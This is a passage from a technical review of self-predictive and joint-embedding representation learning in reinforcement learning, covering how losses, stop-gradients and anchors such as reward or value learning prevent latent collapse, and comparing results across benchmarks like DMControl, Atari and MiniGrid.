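| The product AB | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

With two latent dimensions, the best representation consists of the constant and B for BYOL-Π, and the constant and A for BYOL-AC. A is the only feature the agent controls, but its next value can't be predicted better than chance without knowing the action.

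Action conditioning does not help with features that the actions do not affect. Their variance across actions is zero, so the losses with and without action conditioning give them the same score. In the earlier example, where x flips with probability 0.1 and y with probability 0.01, a two-dimensional latent would still lose x. The constant feature also keeps its top score. Predictability remains the only criterion, regardless of what control requires. This matters for unstable modes, which are deviations that grow unless the agent corrects them.

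The action-conditioned score depends less on the agent's policy. If the agent chooses "keep" with probability q, A's mean eigenvalue is 0.9(2q − 1), so BYOL-Π scores A above B once q exceeds about 0.78. BYOL-AC gives A a score of 0.81 for every q. This is consistent with the policy-perturbation test by Khetarpal and colleagues, in which BYOL-AC's feature space changed least in 76% to 91% of runs.

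### Experiments with BYOL-AC and BYOL-VAR

The variance itself can serve as a score. Khetarpal and colleagues obtained it by subtracting the BYOL-Π loss from the BYOL-AC loss, and named the result BYOL-VAR. In the example, it favours A and the product AB and gives the constant a score of zero.

They trained all three on random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, using 4 latent dimensions, and then measured how well a linear function of the features could fit three quantities. One was the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average.

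| Loss | Error on state values | Error on action values | Error on advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Π | 6.32 | 8.31 | 0.76 |
| BYOL-AC | 6.48 | 8.01 | 0.61 |
| BYOL-VAR | 10,005.53 | 10,005.97 | 0.43 |

The differences between BYOL-Π and BYOL-AC on values are small, and for action values they are within statistical error. BYOL-VAR's very large errors probably come from the missing constant. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average reward is multiplied by 100 in the values, and this factor becomes 10,000 when squared.

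The researchers also added the losses to two deep agents that learned from reward. They tested V-MPO, a policy-gradient agent, on four MiniGrid tasks, such as finding a key to unlock a door. BYOL-AC did best on three and matched BYOL-Π on the fourth, while BYOL-VAR struggled on all four. BYOL-VAR subtracts the BYOL-Π loss, which trains the encoder to make the BYOL-Π prediction worse and removes features the agent needs. With DQN, BYOL-AC beat BYOL-Π on CartPole and MountainCar and matched it on Acrobot.

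In the 2024 preprint, Khetarpal and colleagues concluded that BYOL-AC was better overall. In the version published in 2025, they instead say that the two perform very similarly on many tasks or that the better one depends on the task. They attribute this to a mismatch in the theory, whose objectives correspond to modified value functions rather than the true ones. The deep RL experiments do not directly test whether action conditioning prevents collapse, because the encoders also learned from reward.

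The spectral results need stronger assumptions than before. They require equally frequent states, perpendicular starting columns, and a symmetric Pₐ for every action, meaning that each action is as likely to take the agent from one state to another as to take it back. A random walk along a corridor satisfies the old symmetry assumption, but its "left" action violates the new one. Khetarpal and colleagues call the new assumption strong and impractical, though in their simulations the trace objective still rose on average without it. They add that the bidirectional method of Tang and colleagues could remove the need for the assumption.

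*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) keeps the linear setting, but its model predicts a state sampled from the discounted future instead of the next state. Training then approximates a spectral decomposition of the successor representation, which records how often the policy will visit each state later.

### What value learning contributes

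A constant latent still predicts itself perfectly after every action, so conditioning on actions does not remove the trivial solution. Ni and colleagues worked out which further conditions do. Their encoder maps a history of observations and actions to a latent, and they distinguish three conditions:

- Reward prediction: the latent and action determine the expected reward.
- Latent prediction: the latent and action determine the probability distribution of the next latent.
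- Value: histories with the same latent have the same optimal value for every action.

They call a representation self-predictive if it satisfies the reward and latent conditions. Such a representation also satisfies the value condition. Ni and colleagues proved a partial converse, which is that latent prediction and correct optimal values together imply reward prediction. The reason is that the Bellman equation can be solved for the reward:

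r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)]

The right side depends only on the latent and action, so the left side does too. In principle, an agent that learns values and predicts its own latents therefore needs no separate reward model. This puts SPR and PBL, which do not predict rewards, in the same class as DeepMDP and EfficientZero, which do.

Latent prediction can separate states that value learning alone would allow to share a latent. Suppose γ is 0.5 and there is only one action. State 1 gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards. State 2 gives nothing now and a reward of 2 on the next step. Both have a value of 1, so value learning would allow them to share a latent. But their successors have values of 0 and 2, so the successors need different latents. One shared latent cannot predict both, so adding latent prediction separates states 1 and 2.

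The theorem assumes the values are already correct. Early in a task with rare rewards, an agent may estimate a value of zero everywhere, and a constant latent fits that estimate perfectly.

### Practical losses in random environments

The latent condition concerns the whole distribution of the next latent, but the usual squared loss targets only its mean. Suppose one state always leads to a latent of 0, while another leads to −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both have an expected next latent of 0, so a squared loss does not train the encoder to distinguish the two states.

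A KL loss can in principle distinguish between distributions. However, Ni and colleagues proved that the practical KL loss, like the squared loss, is only an upper bound on the ideal loss unless the environment is deterministic. Computing the ideal loss would require several independent next observations from the same history and action, and an agent usually records only one.

A stop-gradient removes part of this bias. The model then predicts the expected next latent correctly at every point where training with the squared loss can settle. Without a stop-gradient, the prediction at such a point may not be correct, because the encoder can also lower the loss by making its own targets less random.

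### Experiments with a single auxiliary loss

To test these ideas, Ni and colleagues added one latent-prediction loss to standard agents. Setting the loss's weight to zero gave a purely value-based agent, and replacing the next latent with the next observation gave one that predicted observations. All three agents used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so differences in performance came from the representation.

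Adding latent prediction to value learning made agents learn much faster on every MuJoCo task tested except Humanoid. Removing the stop-gradient from the prediction target lowered returns and the rank of the representation, whether the loss was squared error or KL divergence in either direction. Rank fell less with KL divergence.

The researchers then added between 16 and 256 dimensions of random noise to the observations. As the noise grew, observation prediction deteriorated much faster than latent prediction, as expected if it uses capacity to predict the noise. Value learning on its own did even worse, which surprised the researchers because it doesn't need to predict noise. With 128 noise dimensions, all the methods did badly on the four-legged Ant task.

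Observation prediction performed best on the 20 MiniGrid tasks, where observations are noise-free and rewards are rare, followed by latent prediction and then value learning alone. Ni and colleagues also trained the encoder only on reward and latent prediction, without updates from value learning. This performed markedly worse than training everything together. DeepMDP's encoder had collapsed on Atari under similar conditions, so weak anchoring by rare rewards is a plausible cause here, though the returns alone are not enough to confirm it.

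### Auxiliary labels and guaranteed distinctions

In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved which observations an anchored encoder cannot merge. Their model has an encoder, a predictor and an extra head that computes a label p(o) from the latent. The label can be the reward or any other function of the observation. The model has no stop-gradient or target network.

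The theorem applies to deterministic environments. It builds a list of distinguishable pairs of observations:

1. List every pair whose labels differ.
2. Add every pair for which some action leads to a pair already on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing.

If the latent-prediction loss and the label loss are both zero everywhere, the two observations in each listed pair have different latents. If they shared a latent, the predictor would give them the same latents after any sequence of actions, and the head would compute the same labels at every step. This contradicts the fact that, for each listed pair, some sequence of actions leads to different labels.

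Yu and colleagues tested this on images of zero to eight objects, with actions that add or remove one. The label was a reward of 1 for exactly four objects and 0 otherwise. Although the label has only two values, the theorem predicts at least nine latents. Three and five objects both have a label of 0, but they need different latents because adding an object gives four and six, whose labels differ.

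| Training signal | Resulting latents |
|---|---|
| Latent prediction and reward label | nine clusters, one per count |
| Reward label only | about three coarse groups |
| Latent prediction only | complete collapse |
| Latent prediction and a random 256-dimensional label | well separated, but not by count |

The combination preserved distinctions that neither loss preserved alone. However, the clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, and the plots show them at their most compact. The theorem permits this spreading because it doesn't require equivalent observations to share a latent.

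The theorem does not cover the random-label experiment, because the two losses cannot both reach zero. The environment resamples the objects' positions at every step, so a latent that retains positions cannot predict its successor exactly. A separate decoder could still recover positions and part of the colour and shape from these latents, which suggests that a label can preserve information even when the theorem's conditions fail.

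### When the losses are small but not zero

Real training never reaches zero loss, and a guarantee that two latents differ does not say by how much. Suppose the labels of two observations differ by Δ after the same k actions. Let δ be the largest one-step prediction error and ε the largest label error. Suppose also that the predictor multiplies distances between latents by at most K, and the label head by at most M. Following the proof with these errors included shows that the distance d between the two latents satisfies

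d ≥ [(Δ − 2ε)/M − 2δ(1 + K + … + Kᵏ⁻¹)] / Kᵏ

With Δ = 1, M = 1, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and K = 1, the bound stays above zero for label differences up to 44 steps away. If K is 2 instead, it guarantees a latent distance of only 0.009 at five steps and nothing at six. The bound therefore gives the least protection to distinctions that show up in the label only after many steps. A large M also weakens the bound, because a steep head can output different labels for two latents whose tiny difference would barely affect a distance-based planner.

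These are worst-case errors, whereas training minimises average error. As with DeepMDP's guarantee, a representation can collapse completely and still have a tiny average loss if the label rarely varies, which may be true of a hazard label.

Missing data weakens the guarantee further. In the version of the theorem for finite datasets, an action can separate two observations only if the data contains that action taken from both. The guarantee doesn't cover observations that appear only as outcomes. More data can add to the pairs guaranteed to be separated but never removes any.

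Even with perfect training and unlimited data, no loss penalises merging two observations if every sequence of actions produces the same labels from both. In the counting environment, a decoder could not recover shape, colour or position from the reward-trained latents. If the designers later added a penalty for red objects, an agent that planned with those latents could not take it into account. A richer label helps only if the designers anticipate what it needs to include or use nearly the whole observation as the label. The latent then needs enough capacity to hold all that information.

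### Theory without symmetry or linearity

Several papers from 2026 allow asymmetric transitions or nonlinear encoders. They replace the stop-gradient with an explicit term against collapse, so they do not explain why stop-gradients often work in large networks.

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a separate matrix for each action. Each matrix contains the normalised probabilities of observing each pair of successive states, and may be asymmetric. The loss penalises overlap between predicted latents and the latents of unrelated observations. For a k-dimensional latent, the minimum loss is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared singular values beyond the k largest. The paper bounds planning regret, the reduction in the probability of reaching the goal, by a constant times the planning horizon times the square root of the remaining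 loss.

This bound is of little use for compressed latents. The multi-step version assumes deterministic transitions, for which every nonzero singular value of the matrix is 1. A latent with fewer dimensions than there are possible next states therefore leaves a loss of at least 1, and the bound exceeds the largest possible regret. A good planner could still exist, but the theorem could not be used to prove it.

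*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) drops the assumptions that the model is linear and that features evolve independently. It considers an ideal JEPA whose penalty fixes how much information the latent holds. Among the feature sets that fit this amount, training selects the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values.

Consider a traffic light that is red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist who obeys the previous light. Each alone carries zero bits of information about its own future. Together they carry one bit, because the current light determines the cyclist's next move. Ranking features one at a time would miss this. But the pair takes up two bits of capacity. Two independent binary variables that each flip with probability 0.01 would carry about 1.84 bits in the same capacity, so training would select them instead.

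Levy and colleagues tested the idea with collages of small photographs and a three-dimensional latent. As they made a randomly changing light more useful for predicting which photograph would change, the light became easier to read from the latent. In another experiment, photographs C and D often copied each other, as did A and B. Adding a loss for reconstructing only C made both C and D easier to recover, and A and B harder. They ran each setting only once, but the result suggests that when capacity is limited, training on a label can preserve related features outside the label while displacing unrelated ones.

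Their theory also implies that giving the predictor the action favours features that the agent affects, which is consistent with the variance relation. They did not test this with real actions.

Recovering the environment's true state variables in the latent would rule out selective collapse. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that the latent can recover each variable separately, up to relabelling and rescaling, under nonlinear dynamics. The result requires that the observation reveal the full state and that training reach the global minimum of a loss that also rewards high entropy in the latents. It also requires 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects for d state variables, so ten variables require 21 actions. These may be different settings of one continuous control.

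*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if states are Gaussian, training can recover both the states and the controlled dynamics up to a rotation or reflection. This again requires actions that vary enough in each situation. The error in predicting the effects of actions the agent did not take can grow in inverse proportion to that variation.

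Data from a competent agent may fail this requirement, because such an agent tends to take the same action in the same situation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies latent prediction with SIGReg and reports a related problem on the Reacher arm. The latent recovered the arm's state when random motion spread the data evenly over the possible states, but not when the data came from a goal-directed policy.

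## Comparisons of anti-collapse losses for control from pixels

None of these theorems covers the large nonlinear networks that agents use to act from camera images, so the loss for such an agent still has to be chosen by experiment. Since 2021, several groups have trained the same agent with different auxiliary losses and compared the returns. Their rankings of the losses conflict, and data augmentation alone explains much of the gain on some benchmarks.

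### Auxiliary losses against augmentation alone

The broadest comparison is by Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* They added auxiliary losses to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control. The losses fall into four groups:

- Pairwise losses train the encoder to give two augmented versions of an image similar latents. Examples are CURL, which is contrastive, BYOL, and SimSiam, which has no moving-average target.
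- Transformation losses train a classifier to recognise how the researchers altered the input, for example by rotating an image or swapping two frames.
- Reconstruction losses recover the image, sometimes from a partly masked copy.
- Context losses predict some of the next latent, the action and the reward from the rest of the transition. Only this group includes latent self-prediction over time.

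The main tests used six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), with 100,000 steps and ten seeds per task. Of 19 agents with an auxiliary loss, 11 did no better than SAC with augmentation alone. No single loss beat RAD or DrQ, two agents that rely entirely on well-chosen augmentation. An automated search over weighted combinations of losses found one that slightly beat RAD but not DrQ.

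SimSiam and the frame-order classifier did worse than SAC without any augmentation. Collapse could explain SimSiam's result, since a constant latent minimises its loss. A constant latent would prevent the classifier from telling the two frame orders apart, so its loss evidently harmed the agent in some way other than collapse.

As Li and colleagues strengthened the augmentation by cropping images more heavily, scores on a running task rose and then fell. On a real robot arm, SAC learned no effective policy without augmentation, but with it SAC beat CURL, DrQ and a combination of losses from the search. Augmentation does not penalise a constant latent, so these gains suggest that value learning was already preventing complete collapse in the baseline.

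### Moving backgrounds and reward prediction

*Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) tested SAC without augmentation but with two extra losses, one for predicting the reward and one for predicting the next latent. Value learning was not enough when natural videos played behind the robots in six DMControl tasks.

Removing the reward loss caused a sharp drop in performance. Tomar and colleagues concluded that all observations had collapsed to one latent, although the evidence they present is the drop in returns. With plain backgrounds, value learning provided enough signal to learn efficiently. They suggest that moving backgrounds make early value estimates too noisy to provide that signal. A contrastive version of the latent loss prevented the collapse, but the agent still performed far worse than the one with reward prediction.

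Removing the latent loss instead caused only a slight dip. In this setting, latent prediction therefore helped slightly but added a risk of collapse.

As with DeepMDP, reward prediction does little to prevent collapse when rewards are rare. On a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup, reconstructing only the robot against a black background was enough for robust performance. This approach requires knowing which pixels matter, and the designers of a real system may not know that.

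The same experiments help explain why cropping works so well. With the standard camera, the robot is always in the middle of the image, so cropping removes only background. Flipping and rotating the images, which leave the background in place, worked no better than using no augmentation. On two tasks, the agent trained with cropping scored 0.34 with the standard camera, 0.30 with the robot off-centre and 0.23 with the camera zoomed out. Tomar and colleagues call this a drastic fall, but the reported errors are about 0.1, so the trend is less certain than they suggest.

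### Self-prediction against observation prediction

*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) compared latent self-prediction with predicting the next observation. It extended the linear theory from 2022 and found that which loss works better depends on whether value learning also trains the encoder.

When each loss is used on its own, observation prediction leads to the top singular vectors of the transition matrix P, while self-prediction tends towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, at least when all the eigenvalues are real and positive. The top singular vectors are the best low-dimensional features when the reward is unknown, so observation prediction should do better here.

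Adding value learning can reverse this. Suppose the reward is a combination of eigenvectors of P, with no more eigenvectors than latent dimensions. An encoder that represents those eigenvectors can fit the values exactly. Self-prediction leaves this solution unchanged because the expected next value of each eigenvector is a multiple of its current value. Observation prediction generally changes it by moving the encoder towards the singular vectors.

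This conflict can disappear when P is symmetric, so Voelcker and colleagues' statement that it arises whenever the top singular vectors leave out part of the reward is too broad. In the earlier example with x and y, if the reward depends only on x, a two-dimensional latent that represents the constant and x fits the values exactly and is a stationary point of both combined losses. Voelcker and colleagues also left open whether training with self-prediction would stay at the good solution.

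Experiments tested the theory with DQN on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, using 30 seeds. When added to value learning, neither loss did worse than plain DQN, and self-prediction beat observation prediction in three games. When only the auxiliary loss trained the encoder, observation prediction was clearly better, and self-prediction learned nothing useful in several games. The scores do not show whether the self-predictive latents became constant or encoded predictable information that was irrelevant to playing the game.

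Seaquest, the game with the rarest rewards, was an exception. There, observation prediction worked much better alone than alongside value learning.

Further experiments added distracting channels to the observations. When these contained random noise, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. When they showed two copies of another game played with random actions, no loss had a clear advantage and several agents learned nothing. Another game is harder to ignore than noise, perhaps because much of it is predictable and self-prediction favours predictable features.

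An agent can also combine self-prediction with image prediction. In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, OG-SPR, to predict the next image, latents five steps ahead and the rewards of the next few steps, alongside value learning. It averaged 626 out of a maximum of 1,000 on 28 DMControl tasks. The average fell to 615 without image prediction and 608 without self-prediction.

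OG-SPR applies its self-prediction loss through two linear adapter layers, which leave the shared representation freer to fit the other losses. Without the adapters, the average was 597, lower than the average without self-prediction.

Liu and colleagues also froze the trained networks and used linear probes to recover the robot's true state. The agent without observation prediction generally encoded the current state more accurately, while the agent without self-prediction was better at predicting the next state. Self-prediction had therefore not collapsed the latents, although value learning may have helped prevent collapse.

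### World models without a decoder

Dreamer's decoder-free successors replace reconstruction with other losses. *R2-Dreamer* uses a redundancy-reduction loss called Barlow Twins. For each image, the encoder produces a vector e, and a linear layer computes a second vector k from the complete latent state of the recurrent state-space model. If Cᵢⱼ is the correlation across the batch between dimension i of k and dimension j of e, the loss is

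L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

With a constant encoder, every correlation is zero and the loss equals the number of dimensions, d. If all dimensions of both vectors carried the same signal, the first sum would be zero, but the second, which is weighted by α, would be d(d − 1). The loss thus penalises both complete and dimensional collapse, but it does not prevent selective collapse, because many sets of uncorrelated features can minimise it.

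The loss has a stop-gradient on e. If e is already constant, the correlations stay at zero however k changes, so the loss has no gradient. The loss can therefore help prevent complete collapse but cannot reverse it. It also does not train the model to predict the future, because k comes from a latent that already includes information from the same image. The KL terms still train the model to make those predictions.

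R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 DMControl tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, with five seeds each. Training for a million steps took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for a version with a decoder. DreamerPro is a decoder-free agent that compares augmented views. Without augmentation, its scores fell almost to those of a Dreamer with neither a decoder nor a replacement loss. The paper calls this collapse, based on the scores.

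R2-Dreamer's clearest advantage was on DMC-Subtle, five tasks in which the important objects are only a few pixels wide. It beat every baseline there by a wide margin, which fits the earlier finding that reconstruction neglects small objects. Adding augmentation made R2-Dreamer significantly worse on these tasks.

Dreamer-CDP, Hauri and Zenke's decoder-free agent, predicts forward in time, but constant latents would still optimise its cosine loss. It therefore depends on its stop-gradient, fast predictor and other losses to avoid collapse. It scored 16.2% on Crafter, well above two other decoder-free agents, MuDreamer (7.3%) and DreamerPro (4.7%). However, DreamerV3 with a better method of choosing past experience to train on reached 19.4%.

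*JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) replaces direct latent prediction with diffusion. A network is trained to remove noise added to the next latent, given recent latents and actions. To predict future latents, it starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps. This lets it represent several possible outcomes, whereas a network trained to predict the latent directly with a squared loss learns only their average.

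The trivial solution still exists with diffusion. If every clean latent is c, the network can always output c and achieve zero loss. JEDI therefore uses a stop-gradient on the target, an encoder learning rate 0.3 times that of the denoising network, and losses for predicting rewards and the end of an episode. It also limits each latent value to between −3 and 3, but this does not stop the latents from becoming identical.

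On the 26 games of Atari 100k, JEDI had a mean human-normalised score of 1.450, compared with 1.459 for DIAMOND, a similar model that applies diffusion to pixels. JEDI took 38 hours to train, while DIAMOND took 98. In tests on five games, blocking the diffusion loss from training the encoder lowered scores, and a separately trained reconstruction encoder did worst. The ablations did not include a version without the stop-gradient, so they do not show how much it contributes.

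Lim and colleagues also made three games less predictable by varying how long each action lasted, and JEDI consistently outperformed DreamerV3 on them. This comparison does not isolate the effect of diffusion, because DreamerV3's latents are also stochastic and the agents differ in many other ways.

### Results side by side

The anchor is any training signal for the encoder other than the loss being tested. Most of the comparisons rank agents by return, so "collapse" in them often means only a sharp drop in return.

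| Comparison | Loss | Anchor | Benchmark | Result | Evidence about collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 19 single or combined losses | value learning | 6 DMControl tasks, 10 seeds | 11 no better than augmentation alone | the ranking uses return |
| Tomar and colleagues | latent prediction | reward prediction, value learning | 6 DMControl tasks with video backgrounds, 5 seeds | large drop without reward prediction | inferred from return |
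| Voelcker and colleagues | latent prediction | value learning | 5 MinAtar games, 30 seeds | better than observation prediction in 3 games | the ranking uses return |
| Voelcker and colleagues | latent prediction | none | 5 MinAtar games, 30 seeds | nothing useful learned in several games | the ranking uses return |
| Liu and colleagues | latent prediction | image, reward and value prediction | 28 DMControl tasks, 5 seeds | 626, or 608 without the loss | measured with linear probes |
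| *R2-Dreamer* | redundancy reduction | reward prediction, KL terms | 20 DMControl tasks, 5 seeds | similar to DreamerV3 | inferred from return |
| Hauri and Zenke | deterministic latent prediction | reward prediction, KL terms | Crafter, 7 runs | 16.2%, or 3.2% without the loss | return and example images from a separate decoder |
| Lim and colleagues | latent diffusion | reward and termination prediction | 26 Atari games, 5 seeds | 1.450, against 1.459 for pixel diffusion | the ranking uses return |

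### Why the rankings disagree

Augmentation accounts for some of the conflict, but its effect varies between studies. It doubled Rainbow's mean Atari score in the SPR experiments. Li and colleagues found that it made a similar agent worse on seven Atari games, and Rainbow with augmentation came last in Tomar and colleagues' Atari tests. Tomar and colleagues attribute this to Rainbow predicting a distribution of returns, but the Rainbow agent in the SPR experiments also predicts one. The exact augmentation and training settings probably matter.

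Tomar and colleagues also reran SPR without augmentation or dropout, and it did no better than its Rainbow baseline. The original test without augmentation had used dropout, so dropout may have produced some of the improvement that seemed to come from latent prediction.

The best loss also depends on the type of distractor. Dreamer performed well with plain backgrounds, but with videos behind the robots it failed on some tasks and did worse than the simpler agent on most. DMC-Subtle shrinks the relevant objects but leaves the background still, so it does not test this problem. The R2-Dreamer paper predicts that its loss will cope with moving backgrounds but does not test this.

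How much an auxiliary loss helps depends on how dense the rewards are. On Atari games with frequent rewards, SPR's lead over its baseline shrank sharply. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and conjectures that it helps retain information when rewards provide little. MuDreamer matches Dreamer on Atari and DMControl but falls well behind it on Crafter. Hauri and Zenke attribute this gap to the weak training signal that actions provide in Crafter.

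Tuning can decide a close comparison. Lim and colleagues trained JEDI with two batch sizes and reported the better result for each game. If the batch sizes were equally good and their results independent, this choice would raise each game's expected score by 0.56 standard errors, so the 0.009 difference between JEDI and DIAMOND does not show which is better. Liu and colleagues chose the weight of their self-prediction loss using two of the 28 test tasks. One of these tasks was to control a simulated dog, and OG-SPR later made some of its largest gains on dog tasks.

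The number of seeds ranges from five to 30, and an average over five has a standard error about 2.4 times as large as an average over 30. Dreamer-CDP leads DreamerV3 on Crafter by 1.7 percentage points. If both scores come from seven runs, the standard error of that difference is about 1.0, so the lead could be due to chance. Dreamer-CDP's lead of 8.9 points over MuDreamer is much too large to be due to chance.

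The way researchers average scores can matter as much as the number of seeds. Removing self-prediction lowers OG-SPR's raw average by 3%, but lowers its normalised average by 48%. The normalised average subtracts random play's score from both OG-SPR's score and that of DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, then divides the first result by the second on each task. This gives great weight to tasks where DrQ-v2 barely scores. In one humanoid walking task, DrQ-v2 scores 2 out of 1,000 and OG-SPR scores 15. If random play scored 1, OG-SPR's normalised score would be 14, and this task alone would add 0.5 to the average over 28 tasks. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to such tasks because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. By that measure, removing observation prediction raises OG-SPR's normalised score from 1.61 to 1.63.

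## Joint-embedding world models built for planning

In most comparisons of anti-collapse losses, the agents also learned from reward, which partly protected their encoders from collapse. World models built for planning usually lack this protection because they learn from recorded observations and actions without rewards. The user specifies a task afterwards with an image of the goal.

In a 2022 position paper, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed that machines learn world models by predicting representations instead of pixels, and then use those models to plan. Such a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) needs a mechanism to prevent collapse. *World Modeling through Spectral Alignment* (2026) points out that the choice of mechanism also influences which information the latent representation retains.

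### Slow features

Vlad Sobal, LeCun and others tested the idea the same year in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). They trained JEPAs on a million short videos of a moving dot, where each action specified the dot's next displacement. One version used the VICReg penalties and another used a contrastive loss. They then used a linear probe to predict the dot's location from the latent.

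The probe located the dot well when background noise changed in every frame. Both versions failed when the noise differed between videos but stayed fixed within each one. Replacing the noise with a single stationary dot caused a similar drop. A model trained on reconstruction worked with fixed noise unless the noise was very bright.

Suppose the encoder copies the fixed Gaussian noise in each video's background into the latent. The latent never changes within a video, so a predictor that returns its input has zero error. The noise values vary across videos and are uncorrelated, so the variance and covariance penalties are also zero. The total loss is zero, although the latent contains nothing about the dot. A latent that tracked the dot could also achieve a low loss, because the actions determine the dot's motion, but the loss doesn't favour it. The contrastive loss has the same weakness,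 because the background alone distinguishes the videos.

This selective collapse may affect more realistic models. The researchers suggested that a JEPA trained on dashboard video could represent clouds rather than the behaviour of other drivers.

*Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) reports the same failure in LeWorldModel and calls it static collapse. On a version of the Cube task with random backgrounds, the latents clustered by episode regardless of what the robot was doing, and planning success dropped substantially. SIGReg cannot prevent this, because latents that copy Gaussian noise already have the distribution it requires. The paper proposes a contrastive loss whose negatives share the same background, so the model has to use what moved to tell them apart.

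### PLDM and its many penalties

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model). Its encoder maps the first observation to a latent, and its predictor then uses the recorded actions to predict each later latent in turn. Each predicted latent is trained to match the encoding of the observation that followed.

Maes and colleagues list seven terms in PLDM's loss, two of which they found only in the released code. The last column gives the weights they used to compare PLDM with LeWorldModel.

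| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | distance between predicted and encoded latents | 1 |
| Variance | dimensions with a standard deviation below 1 across the batch | 18 |
| Covariance | covariance between dimensions across the batch | 12 |
| Temporal similarity | distance between successive latents | 0.2 |
| Temporal variance | dimensions with a standard deviation below 1 within a trajectory | 0.7 |
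| Temporal covariance | covariance between dimensions within a trajectory | 0 |
| Inverse dynamics | error in the action predicted from two successive latents | 0 |

Only the temporal variance and inverse dynamics terms penalise a latent that copies a fixed background. The temporal similarity term actually favours it.

Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, tested a similar model without the temporal variance and covariance terms. The model had to navigate between two rooms whose dividing wall moved between episodes. The full model succeeded in 97% of episodes, but removing inverse dynamics reduced this to 1%. Removing either its variance or its covariance term lowered success by about 50 percentage points, and removing temporal similarity lowered it by about 35. The researchers attribute the 1% success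 rate to the problem found in the moving-dot experiments. The slow feature here is presumably the wall, which never moves within an episode.

PLDM's main drawback is that its loss weights are hard to tune. A grid search over n values for each of the six weights requires n⁶ training runs. Maes and colleagues searched 256 configurations on PushT and used the best one for all tasks. That configuration gave inverse dynamics a weight of zero, so their comparison omits a loss that PLDM originally included to prevent collapse. They also found PLDM's training curves noisy.

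PLDM adapts well to new situations. When Sobal and colleagues trained it and five methods that learn policies directly on a few maze layouts, then tested all six on new layouts, only PLDM solved the task. A user can also change PLDM's task without retraining, for example by reversing the sign of the planning cost so that the agent avoids a state instead of approaching it. In a fixed two-room environment with good data, however, PLDM reached 79.6% of goals, while the other five methods reached between 86% and 100%.

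### Frozen encoders in DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2

DINO-WM trains only a predictor. Its frozen encoder is DINOv2, which had already learned from about 142 million images.

V-JEPA 2 is trained in two stages. The first stage trains an encoder on video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their latents, with targets from an EMA copy of the encoder. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictor that takes robot actions as input. The frozen encoder can't collapse in the second stage, but the first stage still needs a mechanism to prevent collapse.

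Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, studied what else matters once the encoder is frozen. Starting from DINO-WM, they varied one component at a time, including the encoder, the predictor and the planner. The best settings depended on the task:

| Component | Simulated navigation | Real robot manipulation |
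|---|---|---|
| Encoder | small DINOv2 | large DINOv3 |
| Predictor depth | 6 layers | 12 layers |
| Steps predicted during training | up to 2 | up to 6 |
| Frames of context | 3 | 5 |
| Planner | cross-entropy method | cross-entropy method |

The combined model outperformed both DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC. DINO encoders performed best in both settings, ahead of V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. Terver and colleagues had noted that detailed local features preserve the spatial information these tasks need. The study doesn't compare remedies for collapse, because every encoder it tested was frozen, but it does show that many other design choices affect performance even when collapse is avoided.

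A frozen encoder may also lack information that control needs. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on pairs of successive latents from a robot arm. The correlation between the gripper's true and predicted velocity was 0.20 for DINOv2 and 0.44 for LeWorldModel. DINOv2 did better on the gripper's rotation, which LeWorldModel's encoder had largely lost.

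DINO-WM is also slow at planning. It represents each image with about 200 times as many vectors as LeWorldModel, which made its planning 48 times slower in tests by Maes and colleagues. When they gave both models the same amount of compute for planning, LeWorldModel did much better on PushT and Cube.

### Moving-average targets and early collapse

An EMA target makes collapse harder to reach, but *World Modeling through Spectral Alignment* notes that a collapsed encoder would still minimise the loss. Training therefore has to avoid that solution.

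One risk is early collapse, which *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* attributes to a target too close to the encoder. The gap between them depends on how fast the encoder changes and on the EMA coefficient τ, the share of the old target kept at each update. If the encoder's weights move by v at each update, the gap settles at τv/(1 − τ). The target is therefore 99 updates behind when τ = 0.99 and 999 behind when τ = 0.999. For a given τ, halving the size of the encoder's updates halves the gap.

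The paper derives an upper bound in which the risk of collapse depends on both the EMA and how the model masks its inputs. It also proposes a metric for detecting the collapsed phase during training. In its experiments this phase ended on its own, so the paper treats it as temporary rather than as a flaw in the objective. A target close to the encoder does not always cause collapse. SPR trained well with a target identical to its encoder, although Q-learning was also training that encoder.

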